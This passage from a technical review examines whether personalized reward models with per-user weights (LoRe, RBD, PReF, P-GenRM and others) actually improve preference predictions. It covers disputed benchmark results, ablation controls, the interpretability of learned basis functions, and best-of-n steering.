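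It is also unclear how the fault could have produced the published PRISM result. LoRe's table gives 71.0% for LoRe and 61.0% for the single reward. The single reward is a linear function of the same embeddings, so it could have detected the brackets just as easily as LoRe. The fault should therefore have raised both scores, to nearly 98% if every pair contained it. Bose and colleagues may have used an earlier version of the code, with a different form of the fault, but no public account explains how LoRe alone could have gained ten points.

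The case against the 71.0% therefore rests on the private correspondence and on the failure of later tests to reproduce it:

| Accuracy on PRISM | Model with one reward for everybody | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, unseen users | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| VRF's comparison, unseen users | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, seen users, corrected code | 59.0% | about 59% |

The three tests differ in their splits, and VRF's comparison used a much smaller network. The single-reward model in the last row is the pretrained model, with no further training on PRISM. Still, neither later test found any advantage for LoRe, let alone one of ten points. Until someone reproduces the 71.0% with correctly formatted data, it shouldn't count as evidence that personal weights help.

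The 71.0% figure appears in the version of the LoRe paper dated 22 April 2025. Bose and colleagues also presented LoRe as a poster at a workshop of ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, but it isn't known whether the poster gave the same numbers. Eldagla and colleagues don't say which version the correspondence was about. Bose and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction, and it isn't known whether they have since fixed the released code.

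In later work, Eldagla and colleagues used LoRe's repository directly and corrected it. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* reports using LoRe's official default settings, but this doesn't establish that it used the faulty preprocessing. The accuracies reported for VRF and Meta Reward Modeling suggest that their data didn't have the fault. Any competent model trained and tested on pairs with this fault should score far above 90%, but every PRISM result in VRF's comparison is below 63%, and Meta Reward Modeling's is 64.9%. The example in the *Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)* card also formats preferred and rejected responses identically. But the card doesn't include the script that prepared PRISM, so it doesn't establish whether Cai and colleagues reused any of LoRe's code.

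## Do personal weights improve predictions for real people?

A personal reward model can beat a pretrained one even if its personal weights contribute nothing, because training on people's choices also improves the shared part of the model. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Carla all prefer the warmer response in pair 3. If a pretrained reward model ranked that pair wrongly because it gave warmth too little weight, any model trained on the three people's choices would correct the mistake, even one that uses the same weights for everyone. Only pair 1, on which Ana and Ben disagree, tests the personal weights.

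### Two controls

The most direct control is to fit the full model, set every personal deviation to zero, and measure accuracy again. Everyone then gets the population direction, while the basis functions, embeddings and training data stay the same, so any drop in accuracy comes from removing the personal deviations.

The other control gives each person somebody else's weights. If Ben's weights predict Ana's choices as well as her own do, her weights contain nothing specific to her. But a drop in accuracy here can overstate the benefit of personal weights, because somebody else's weights can predict worse than the shared weights. Suppose the shared weights predict 65% of Ana's choices, her own weights 67% and Ben's 60%. Replacing Ana's weights with Ben's lowers accuracy by 7 points, although her own weights are only 2 points better than the shared ones.

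*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) found a gap of this kind in a model that reads a user's history. Replacing the user's own history with a random user's lowered the model's score by 10.1 points, but a model trained to work without histories scored only 2.2 points lower than the one with the user's own history. Part of the 10.1-point drop occurs because a random user's history is usually about something else. With histories from more similar users, the drop was 3.5 points.

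Something similar happens in recommender systems that weigh each kind of data about an item, such as text or images, differently for each user. In *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), shuffling these weights between users lowered performance by up to 1.3 percentage points on a dataset of short videos. But personal weights gave no reliable benefit to the least active users, who seemed most likely to gain from them.

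Swapping weights therefore tends to make personalization look more useful than it is. If the swap makes no difference, that is stronger evidence against personal weights than a large difference would be for them.

### Community Alignment

Eldagla and colleagues applied these controls to choices from PRISM and Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

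They built it because the responses in earlier datasets were too alike to reveal some differences between people. If a grieving person never sees a religious condolence next to a secular one, their choices can't show which they prefer. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, participants chose between responses that expressed different values and disagreed widely. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

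If personal weights fail on PRISM, the reason may be that its responses were too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that standard training methods couldn't learn some differences in values from those responses. This explanation is less plausible for Community Alignment, which asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Community Alignment uses this method because it produced at least one response with traditional values 60% of the time, compared with 15% when four responses were drawn in the usual way.

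Eldagla and colleagues used these samples:

| | Community Alignment | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 1,029 |
| Selection | English, at least 50 usable pairs each | all seen users in the published split |
| Median pairs per person | 225 in total | 15 held out |
| Held-out pairs | 9,010 | 15,754 |

The English filter probably removed most of the French, Italian and Brazilian annotators, and with them some of the variety the dataset was meant to capture. Choosing one response out of four yields three pairs, so the 225 pairs could come from as few as 75 choices and may contain less information than 225 independent comparisons.

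The embeddings came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a pretrained reward model that stayed frozen. For Community Alignment, the researchers set aside 20% of conversation turns for validation and another 20% for testing. Splitting by turn prevents pairs from the same choice from appearing in both the training and test data.

### What happens without the personal deviations?

On Community Alignment, RBD was 0.030 more accurate than the pretrained reward model, which scored 0.640. Setting all personal deviations to zero lowered RBD's accuracy by 0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across ranks and random seeds. Out of 9,010 held-out pairs, RBD predicted about 270 more correctly than the pretrained model, and about six more than it did without the personal deviations.

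LoRe did worse than the pretrained model, and its training accuracy suggests why:

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 0.995 | 0.61 |
| RBD | 0.725 | 0.67 |

With a single basis function, LoRe came within 0.004 of the pretrained model. With more functions, it apparently used the added flexibility to memorize the training choices.

RBD's strong penalty kept the personal deviations so small that removing them could hardly have changed anything, but this penalty, the strongest of the five values in the search, was selected by validation accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues also repeated the test with nine penalty strengths, from 16 down to zero. Even with no penalty, the personal deviations changed accuracy by only −0.0012, with a standard deviation of 0.0024.

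Removing the penalty didn't lower accuracy, which is a little surprising because LoRe overfitted badly. Training ends when the validation loss stops improving, so it may have stopped before the deviations grew large. But if larger deviations had predicted the validation choices better, training would have continued.

Too little data per person doesn't seem to explain the result on Community Alignment either. The personal deviations didn't improve predictions for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or for the 37 with at least 250.

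The evidence from PRISM is more limited. Eldagla and colleagues report that a person's own direction was about as accurate as another user's (a difference of about 0.00), but they give no separate figure for removing the deviations. Improving the shared weights clearly helped on PRISM, where the population direction scored 0.633 and the pretrained model 0.590. In the same set of runs, the population direction scored 0.705 on Community Alignment, well above the 0.67 in the main experiment. Eldagla and colleagues don't explain this difference, so the size of the gain from improving the shared weights is uncertain.

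Pairwise accuracy also can't detect some differences between people, such as how they use a rating scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 PRISM participants to convert a shared reward into that person's ratings on a 0–100 scale. This reduced rating error by 8.6% compared with using one slope and offset for everybody, but pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3% because a positive slope and an offset don't change the ranking of responses.

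A personal slope can still improve the predicted probabilities, because it acts like the overall size of the weight vector. Raj found that adding one reduced the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%, with most of the gain coming from a minority of users. RBD's personal deviations could have a similar benefit that the accuracy tests would miss, but this benefit wouldn't help to choose a better response.

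### Sixty unseen users

Adapting the model to a new person should be easier than joint training because the basis functions and shared weights are already fixed. Eldagla and colleagues trained RBD on 140 people from Community Alignment, then fitted a personal deviation for each of the other 60. The results in the table are averages over three random seeds.

| Comparisons from the new user | Pretrained reward model | Shared weights only | After adaptation | Change due to adaptation |
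|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.654 | −0.012 ± 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 | −0.011 ± 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.663 | −0.003 ± 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.661 | −0.005 ± 0.003 |

Adaptation never beat the shared weights. With five comparisons it did worse, but by about as much as results vary between seeds, so it isn't certain that adaptation does harm. The starting point can't explain the lack of improvement, because RBD starts each new person at the shared weights.

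Rising accuracy with more examples, which Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both report, is not enough to show that personal weights help. In the table, accuracy rises from 63.8% to 65.4% with five comparisons and to 66.3% with 25, but the shared weights alone score 66.6%. More comparisons only reduced the damage from fitting noise. Without the shared-weights column, the model would appear to be gradually learning what each person wants.

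### Could RBD have found personal differences?

A method that can't detect personal preferences would also report that there are none. Eldagla and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first used the 60 artificial users from the test of negative weights. These users supplied 240 pairs each, about as many as the real people in Community Alignment. On one split, the accuracies were:

| Direction used to score a user's pairs | Accuracy |
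|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 0.480 |
| One direction fitted to everybody | 0.522 |
| Another user's direction | 0.577 |
| The user's own fitted direction | 0.911 |
| The true direction | 1.000 |

The artificial users never contradicted themselves, and the researchers dropped pairs where a user had almost no preference. Averaged over four seeds, a user's own direction beat another user's by 0.40. RBD can therefore find personal differences when they are large and people choose consistently.

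In the other check, the researchers planted a preference in PRISM's real embeddings. For each pair, they replaced the difference between the two embeddings along a chosen direction with an artificial one. An artificial difference half the median length of a real one was enough to give a strong signal. The direction pointed opposite ways for two groups of users. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted preference to 0.83 with it. A single direction for all users reached only 0.57.

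This shows that 15 pairs can be enough, but the planted preference was very strong. If a difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of its length. The planted component was half the length, or 32 times as large. This comparison is rough because real differences aren't spread evenly. The experiment doesn't show whether RBD would find a preference a tenth as strong.

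Both checks also define people's preferences as directions in the same embeddings that RBD uses. They test whether RBD can find a preference that the embeddings represent, but not whether the embeddings represent what real people disagree about. Skywork learned to give one score for everybody, so it may have discarded features that matter to only some people, as the ordinary reward model in Barreto and colleagues' simulations seemed to do. Training the whole network on Community Alignment and then setting the deviations to zero would test this explanation.

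Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist and that they tried only one pretrained model. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed.

### A model that reads a person's earlier choices

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for personalization, but its method does not use a weighted sum of basis functions. Instead, a language model reads some of a person's earlier choices, describes the person's tastes, writes a list of criteria, and scores responses against those criteria. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested it on choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Earlier researchers had filtered both datasets to keep users who seemed to offer the most scope for personalization.

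The table gives percentage accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| P-GenRM with the person's own choices | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM with the choices of eight similar users | 66.9 | 57.7 |

The shared reward model beat VPL and PAL on both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. P-GenRM beat the shared model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 points on PRISM, and each gap was roughly twice its standard error.

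The last row serves as a control that uses other people's histories, and it is fairly demanding because those people were similar users. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 on PRISM. This is some of the best evidence that real people's earlier choices help to predict their later ones. But on PRISM, P-GenRM with similar users' choices also scored well below the shared reward model, so much of the drop may have occurred because the other users' histories were misleading. A person's own history is also more likely to be on the same topic as the new prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

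P-GenRM's lead over the shared model isn't necessarily due to personalization either, because P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before scoring and had extra stages of training. Training a version the same way but without any histories would separate the effect of personalization from the effects of these differences. Zhang, Lin and colleagues do report that when a Llama model with no extra training acted as the judge, its accuracy on PRISM rose from 52.0% to 56.2% when it was given the person's earlier choices. But its accuracy started close to chance, so anybody's choices might have helped by showing what people generally like.

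### PReF's 28 volunteers

In PReF's volunteer study, people judged whole responses written for them. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts and could choose neither, which counted as a tie. The basis functions came from Attributes, the dataset of 84 simulated users. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons and used them to fit the volunteer's weights. The other 15, on randomly chosen prompts, tested those weights. Volunteers didn't know that the study had two parts.

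The test compared GPT-4o's ordinary answer with a revision of it. GPT-4o wrote many revisions, each with randomly chosen traits, such as formal and concise, and PReF picked the one with the highest reward for that volunteer. The win rate was 67% (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

If all 28 × 15 = 420 choices were independent, the interval would be only about half as wide. The extra width fits a histogram in the paper's appendix, in which some volunteers nearly always preferred the revision and others were close to indifferent. (The histogram covers 25 participants, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other three.)

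The 67% doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, because there was no control that used another volunteer's weights or the same weights for everyone. Such a control matters especially here because several of the traits used in the revisions have an obvious favourite, such as polite or rude, engaging or unengaging, and confident or uncertain. From fifteen comparisons, PReF could learn that a volunteer prefers polite, engaging answers, but it would learn the same about almost anyone. Revising an answer may also improve it, whatever the traits.

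A follow-up could include such a control without collecting more training data. For each test prompt, PReF would choose one revision using the volunteer's own weights and another using the average of all the volunteers' weights. The volunteer would then compare the two.

### PRISM's participants two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a comparison in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 of PRISM's participants from 52 countries back to chat with four models, without telling them which was which. Having people judge responses meant for them avoids the common problem of disagreement among outside judges. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), even trained annotators agreed only moderately about how good personalized responses were.

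The researchers trained the personalized model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on the participants' choices from 2023. It described each person by weights on a set of shared vectors, and the weighted sum became an extra input to the language model, so the personal weights affected the text directly, without a reward model. A second version of Llama was trained on the same choices but did not distinguish between participants. The other models were the ordinary Llama and versions with a description of the participant in the prompt.

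| Model | Favourite first response | Average rating (0–100), compared with ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal weights | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's choices together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The shared model, which has no personal weights, achieved about three-quarters of the personalized model's gain in ratings. The remaining difference of 1.5 points was small but significant. The fitted odds imply that participants would prefer the personalized model's first response to ordinary Llama's 59% of the time, but to the shared model's only 53% of the time. The preference for the personalized model over the shared one narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). Participants also ranked the models after full conversations, and there was no significant difference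 in whether the personalized or shared model came first.

The two-year gap could have weakened the effect of the personal weights if people's tastes had changed. But 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

Response length explains part of the gain over ordinary Llama. Both trained models wrote longer answers, and each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the personalized model kept more of its lead than the shared model did. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that personalization has some benefit of its own.

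They also had GPT-4o play each participant, much as in PReF's tests on PRISM. When GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations, it still agreed with their ranking on only about 61% of pairs of models, excluding ties. Even participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings on only about 79%. GPT-4o reproduced the overall popularity of the four models well, but in this test it ranked the shared model above the personalized one. A simulation with errors this large can't show whether personal weights have a small benefit.

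Even the 53% may not be entirely due to personal weights, because the two trained models had different objectives. The personalized model has a generic set of inputs for unknown users, learned from everyone's choices. Replacing each participant's own inputs with the generic ones would be close to setting the personal deviations to zero, but the experiment didn't compare results from the two sets of inputs.

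## Can the basis functions be read as dimensions of value?

Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each basis function as a criterion that people use when they choose, and each weight as how much a person values that criterion. If this reading were right, the model's recommendations to Ana could come with explanations, such as that she likes detail. Researchers could also use the model to study which values people disagree about.

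They argue that a weighted sum should make each function's contribution easier to interpret. Ana's reward for response A is 1.5 higher than for response B. Detail contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and warmth contributes 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so she seems to choose A for its detail, despite B's greater warmth. But we could instead use the sum and the difference of detail and warmth as the functions. A then leads by 1 on the sum and by 3 on the difference, Ana's weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and each function contributes 0.75. Both models make the same predictions for everybody, but their weighted sums suggest different explanations for Ana's choice.

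The contributions are therefore easy to calculate, but they explain a choice only if we have a reason to prefer one set of functions over another. Barreto and colleagues could have looked for such a reason in their simulations, where they knew the 13 features that users cared about. They report how accurately the model predicted choices, but don't compare the learned functions with those features.

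### What the claim requires

To call a basis function a dimension of value, we would want evidence of four things:

- Training again from a different random start, with other people or on another dataset, produces the same function. Quite different vectors can rank responses in much the same way, so the comparison should use the functions' scores on the same response pairs.
- Independent labellers who see high-scoring and low-scoring responses give the function similar names, without knowing which qualities the researchers expect.
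- The function predicts choices on new pairs that differ only in the named quality. If the name is "warmth", rewriting a response to be warmer without changing its advice or length should raise its score. People with a large weight on the function should then choose the warmer version more often than people with a small one.
- The quality is a value, meaning something a person considers good or important, rather than a style of writing.

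Values and style overlap, since politeness can be either, but some cases are clear. Suppose someone asks whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. One response recommends telling the friend and another recommends sparing their feelings, in the same tone and at the same length. A basis function for honesty should score these two responses differently, but give about the same score to two wordings of the same advice.

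### GPT-4's names for PReF's axes

Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name what PReF had learned from Attributes, their dataset of 84 simulated users. They scored all responses with the basis functions and computed the principal components of the scores, the perpendicular axes along which the scores vary most. For each axis, they gave GPT-4 the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses and asked which property best separated the two groups. They then had GPT-4 shorten its answer to a phrase of the form "X vs. Y".

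The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These match two of the seven attributes used to generate the data: length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. Shenfeld and colleagues say they recovered some of the seven. This is a success because PReF learned only from choices and was never given the names of the attributes.

But the data made these traits easy to recover. GPT-4o was told to write responses that were, for example, formal and concise, and then to prefer such responses when making the choices. The responses therefore differed mainly in the planted traits, and the simulated users had no other stated tastes. Real responses differ in many ways at once, and real people may want things that have no short name or that change from topic to topic. The experiment shows that PReF can recover simple traits when a population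 is built from them, but it isn't evidence that real preferences break down into such traits. The seven attributes also mostly concern style, so this dataset could hardly have revealed a dimension of value.

The naming procedure is weak evidence too. Shenfeld and colleagues told GPT-4 that some unknown criterion had sorted the responses, so it would probably have produced a label for a random axis as well. They don't report labels for random axes or from a second labeller. They also don't test the labels on new responses. A simple test would be to give another judge a label and a new pair of responses and ask which should score higher. If the judge's answers matched the function's scores only half the time, the label would be no better than guessing.

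The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses can also answer different prompts. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine terms that depend only on the prompt, so a function could score all responses to business questions highly. GPT-4 might then call the axis "formal" because of the topics. Ranking the responses separately for each prompt would avoid this.

### Why explained variance doesn't identify the right axes

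Shenfeld and colleagues order the axes by explained variance, the share of the total variation in scores that each axis accounts for. The first axis is not necessarily the one people care about most.

Suppose detail and warmth vary independently across responses, with variances of 4 and 1. The first axis is then detail, which explains 80% of the variance. If we multiply the warmth function by 4 and divide everyone's weight on it by 4, no prediction changes, but warmth now has a variance of 16, so it becomes the first axis and explains 80%. PReF's starting point and its penalty on the weights influence these scales, so the axes aren't completely arbitrary, but neither makes a function's scale match how much people care about it.

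Principal components are always uncorrelated, but the qualities people care about may be correlated. If detail and warmth have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the components are their sum and their difference, which explain 75% and 25% of the variance. A labeller would then have to name two mixtures of detail and warmth.

The variance is also between responses rather than between people, so an axis can explain most of it even if everyone has the same weight on that axis, or almost no weight. Eldagla and colleagues' proposed varimax procedure starts from differences between people, which is more relevant to whether the basis functions can be read as dimensions of value.

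### Concepts in the population direction

Eldagla and colleagues interpret the population direction, which doesn't depend on the choice of basis. This direction isn't a basis function, and it can't show how people differ. But their analysis uses real choices and is a more thorough attempt than PReF's to name something a factorized model has learned.

Eldagla and colleagues chose eleven concepts, such as confidence, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 550 pairs of responses, each pair differing in one concept. They used the average difference between the embeddings in a concept's pairs as the concept's direction. They then measured the cosine between each concept's direction and the population direction for 941 people from Community Alignment, and compared these cosines with those of 10,000 random directions.

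Seven concepts had cosines larger than chance would explain:

| Concept | Population direction | Population direction without the pretrained component | Pretrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.252 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.494 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.063 | −0.042 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.408 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.362 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.030 | −0.394 |
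| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.457 |

For the middle column, Eldagla and colleagues removed the part of the population direction that lies along the pretrained reward model's direction. Repetition and factuality then fell to chance level, and the other five concepts stayed above it. Confidence kept 91% of its cosine, helpfulness 79% and even factuality 64%, while fluency's rose slightly. These figures suggest that the population direction does not inherit most of its alignment with the concepts from the pretrained model, although the paper concludes that it does.

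The alignments seem to come from people's choices. When Eldagla and colleagues flipped the choices at random and refitted the model, no concept's alignment exceeded chance. Response length doesn't explain the alignments, since always picking the response with more words would be right for only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs.

They are very small, though. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a magnitude slightly above 0.03 is enough to beat chance. Confidence has the largest cosine of the seven, but its direction accounts for only 0.6% of the population direction's squared length. The seven results also overlap heavily, because the eleven concepts amount to only about 3.5 independent directions.

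Safety and the concept that Eldagla and colleagues call "values" are the closest to what most people mean by values, but they did worst, and neither exceeded chance. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the method could barely tell them apart.

A concept can still matter to the population if its cosine is small. The cosine gives the sign of the average change in reward when a text becomes, say, more confident, but not how large this change is compared with the differences between ordinary responses. For example, the population direction is nearly perpendicular to the pretrained model's direction, with a cosine of 0.01 on PRISM and 0.05 on Community Alignment, yet the two directions' scores on held-out pairs have correlations of 0.63 and 0.75. Dividing each concept's effect on the reward by the typical reward difference between real responses would be more informative and need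 no new data.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Eldagla and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on responses from PRISM. This type of network rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to name than the embedding's coordinates. The researchers then listed the 50 features that best matched each direction.

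The 50-feature lists for the population direction and the pretrained model's direction shared one feature on PRISM and two on Community Alignment. Their Jaccard overlaps, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, were 0.01 and 0.02. Removing the pretrained component left the population's list unchanged on PRISM and kept 43 of its 50 features on Community Alignment.

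Eldagla and colleagues take this as further evidence that the population direction is distinct from the pretrained one. It adds little to the near-zero cosines, and the two directions still rank pairs similarly. They also don't compare the lists from two separate halves of the population, which might differ a lot, as the halves' directions did. They don't describe the features on the lists either, so the analysis detects a difference without identifying what it is.

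### Does the direction reappear?

With enough training, the population direction was almost identical across random starts. Across five splits into training and test data, the average cosine was 0.86. Those training sets share many of the same choices, which helps explain why agreement was lower between the separate halves.

Agreement between datasets was weaker. The shared reward directions fitted to PRISM and Community Alignment had a cosine of 0.03, and their scores had a correlation of 0.61. The PRISM direction predicted 59.8% of Community Alignment's held-out choices correctly, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained model and 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment. Differences in the datasets' participants, prompts or responses could be responsible. If the shared reward changes this much between datasets, we shouldn't expect the individual basis functions, which the data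 determine less well, to stay the same.

### The same concept from two language models

The concept directions depend on which language model wrote the contrasting texts. Eldagla and colleagues generated six of the concepts a second time, with identical instructions but a different model:

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
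| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.67 |

Random variation between texts can't explain the disagreement, because two halves of the same model's texts gave directions with cosines between 0.85 and 0.99. For repetition, the two models' directions had opposite signs, although both sets of texts were correct on inspection. The texts presumably differed in other ways too. For example, one model might make its repetitive responses longer, while the other makes them simpler.

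Repetition pulls the average down, and the other five concepts average 0.85. But even moderate disagreement matters when the alignments are as small as 0.05. The two confidence directions have a cosine of 0.76, so the perpendicular part of each is 65% of its length, which is large enough to create or remove a small alignment. When Eldagla and colleagues scored the population direction against the second model's concepts, the order of the concepts stayed the same, but diversity fell below the threshold for chance. They recommend naming the model that wrote the texts or averaging each concept over several models. PReF's labels need the same caution because they also come from one language model.

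### Principal components of response differences

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtain scoring functions without knowing who made which choice. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. They then use each principal component of these difference vectors as a scoring function. The number of components equals the dimension of the embedding, which is 2,048 or 4,096 in their models. For a new set of preferences, they give each component a weight based on how well it predicts a few example choices.

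This method needs no record of who chose what and no joint training. For a given dataset and embedding, the components are unique apart from their signs (unless two have exactly the same variance), so running the method again produces the same functions.

To see what the components capture, Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 on pairs labelled with qualities such as humour. With embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, component 9 ranked 96.4% of the humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary reward model. Luck can't explain this result, even though it is the best of 100 components on a test of just over 80 pairs. The best of 100 random guessers would get only about 64%.

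Component 9 also tied with component 26 for the highest user-friendliness score, so it isn't simply a humour function. Component 12 was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues didn't examine the components one by one, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't control what each one means.

A set of functions can predict preferences well even if no single function means anything, as the comparison with random directions shows. With weights fitted to five examples of each quality, the components averaged 90.0% accuracy and a hundred random directions reached 84.8%, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary reward model. The random directions gave nearly three-quarters of the components' improvement over the ordinary model. With a larger reward model, the better of two kinds of random direction gave about a third of the improvement.

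The components also depend very little on what people chose. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses turns z into −z, which doesn't change the products zzᵀ that principal component analysis uses. The choices can affect the components only through the average of z, which the method subtracts. The components mainly describe how responses differ, including in ways that nobody cares about.

Luo and colleagues derive a connection between principal components and preference learning, but the derivation has a sign error. They approximate 1 − σ(t) by ½ + ct for small t, and their result requires c to be positive, but c is −¼. With the correct sign and an average z of zero, the only solution to their equation is a weight vector of zero. The derivation therefore does not support reading the directions of greatest variance as preferences.

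### Naming the dimensions in advance

Another option is to choose the dimensions first. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) trains a reward model, ArmoRM, to produce 19 separate scores for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety. A second network sets the weights on these scores based on the context. The weights don't depend on the user, but we could keep the 19 scores fixed and fit personal weights to each user's comparisons.

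The ratings keep the functions from being mixed freely, because a blend of honesty and verbosity would fit the honesty ratings worse. Retraining targets the same 19 qualities, and their names are known in advance. But someone has to rate responses on every quality, and Luo and colleagues point out that such ratings are expensive to collect from people and can be biased when a language model supplies them. The model also can't represent a preference for an unlisted quality, except through a listed one that correlates with it.

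A basis function's name can be wrong even if it was chosen in advance. A rater who likes a response may give it high marks for everything, so the honesty score could partly measure general quality. And if honesty and helpfulness nearly always rise together, a person's comparisons will provide little evidence about how to divide the weight between them. Pairs that differ only in honesty are as necessary here as they are for learned functions.

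*reward-lens* (2026) measures how far through a reward model's network the preference between two responses forms, and compares ArmoRM with a Skywork model that gives a single score. For pairs that differ in safety, the preference forms about 90% of the way through Skywork's network and 78% of the way through ArmoRM's. For verbosity, the figures are 93% and 68%. *reward-lens* attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multiple objectives. The measurement suggests that the two models work differently inside, but it doesn't test whether ArmoRM's honesty score measures honesty.

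As a compromise, Barreto and colleagues also propose adding handcrafted functions for agreed qualities, such as safety and factuality, to the learned ones. The learned functions could then pick up tastes that nobody had listed. This is probably their best argument for interpretability, but it needs an extra condition.

Let s be a handcrafted safety function and φ_1 a learned one, and suppose a person's weights on them are 0.5 and 1. Training could equally well have learned φ_1 + s in place of φ_1. To keep the person's reward the same, their weight on s would have to be −0.5, since

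0.5s + φ_1 = −0.5s + (φ_1 + s)

The person now appears to dislike safety, although every prediction is unchanged.

Developers could prevent this by requiring the learned functions to be uncorrelated with the named ones on a fixed set of response pairs. The named weights would then be unique, as long as the named functions don't duplicate each other. But a person's weight on safety would also include their liking for anything that tends to accompany safety in those pairs, so the weight's meaning would still depend on which pairs were chosen.

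## How is a language model steered once a person's weights are known?

A personal reward can improve responses even if nobody can name its basis functions. The usual method is to train the language model to score well on the reward, but that would take a separate training run for every person. As Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, people can weigh even a few objectives in unlimited ways.

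The weighted sum avoids this problem because the heavy computation involves only the basis functions, which everybody shares. Several existing methods for trading off rewards such as helpfulness and harmlessness accept any weights at the time of use, so a new person's fitted weights can go straight into one of them. Barreto and colleagues call this perhaps the main reason to make the reward linear in the weights.

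### Choosing the best of n responses

In best-of-n, the language model writes n responses, the reward model scores each on the K basis functions, and the person's weights turn those scores into a ranking. Suppose the model writes four responses to the question about sleeping before an exam, including A and B from the earlier example.

| Response (detail, warmth) | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average weights |
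|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1) | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| B (1, 2) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| C (2, 2) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| D (4, 0) | 4.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Ana gets D, Ben gets B and Carla gets C. With the average of their weights, everyone would get C, and Ana would lose 1 point of reward, Ben 0.5 and Carla nothing.

Nearly all the computation in best-of-n goes into writing and scoring the n responses. One pass through the reward model gives all K scores, so a larger K adds almost no computation. Best-of-n also works with negative weights. It needs only finished text, so it can be used with models that can't be retrained, which is why Shenfeld and colleagues used it with GPT-4o in their volunteer study. But it can only choose among the n responses, so Ben can't get a short one if they are all long.

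Barreto and colleagues tested best-of-n on their simulated users with 13 likes and dislikes. Two Gemma 2 models each generated 20 responses to every test prompt. RFM and the ordinary reward model then each selected one response. RFM used 32 basis functions and 30 answers from each of 500 unseen users. The user's true formula determined which selection was better. RFM won more often than the ordinary reward model, and its win rate grew as the number of candidates rose to 40.

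Part of that growth is automatic, because more candidates give the two models more chances to pick different responses. With only one candidate, every round is a draw. But when the models differed, RFM's picks were better, even though the candidates came from a different distribution than the training responses. The result shows that good personal weights lead to better selections for users whose tastes are weighted sums.

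### Guiding each token

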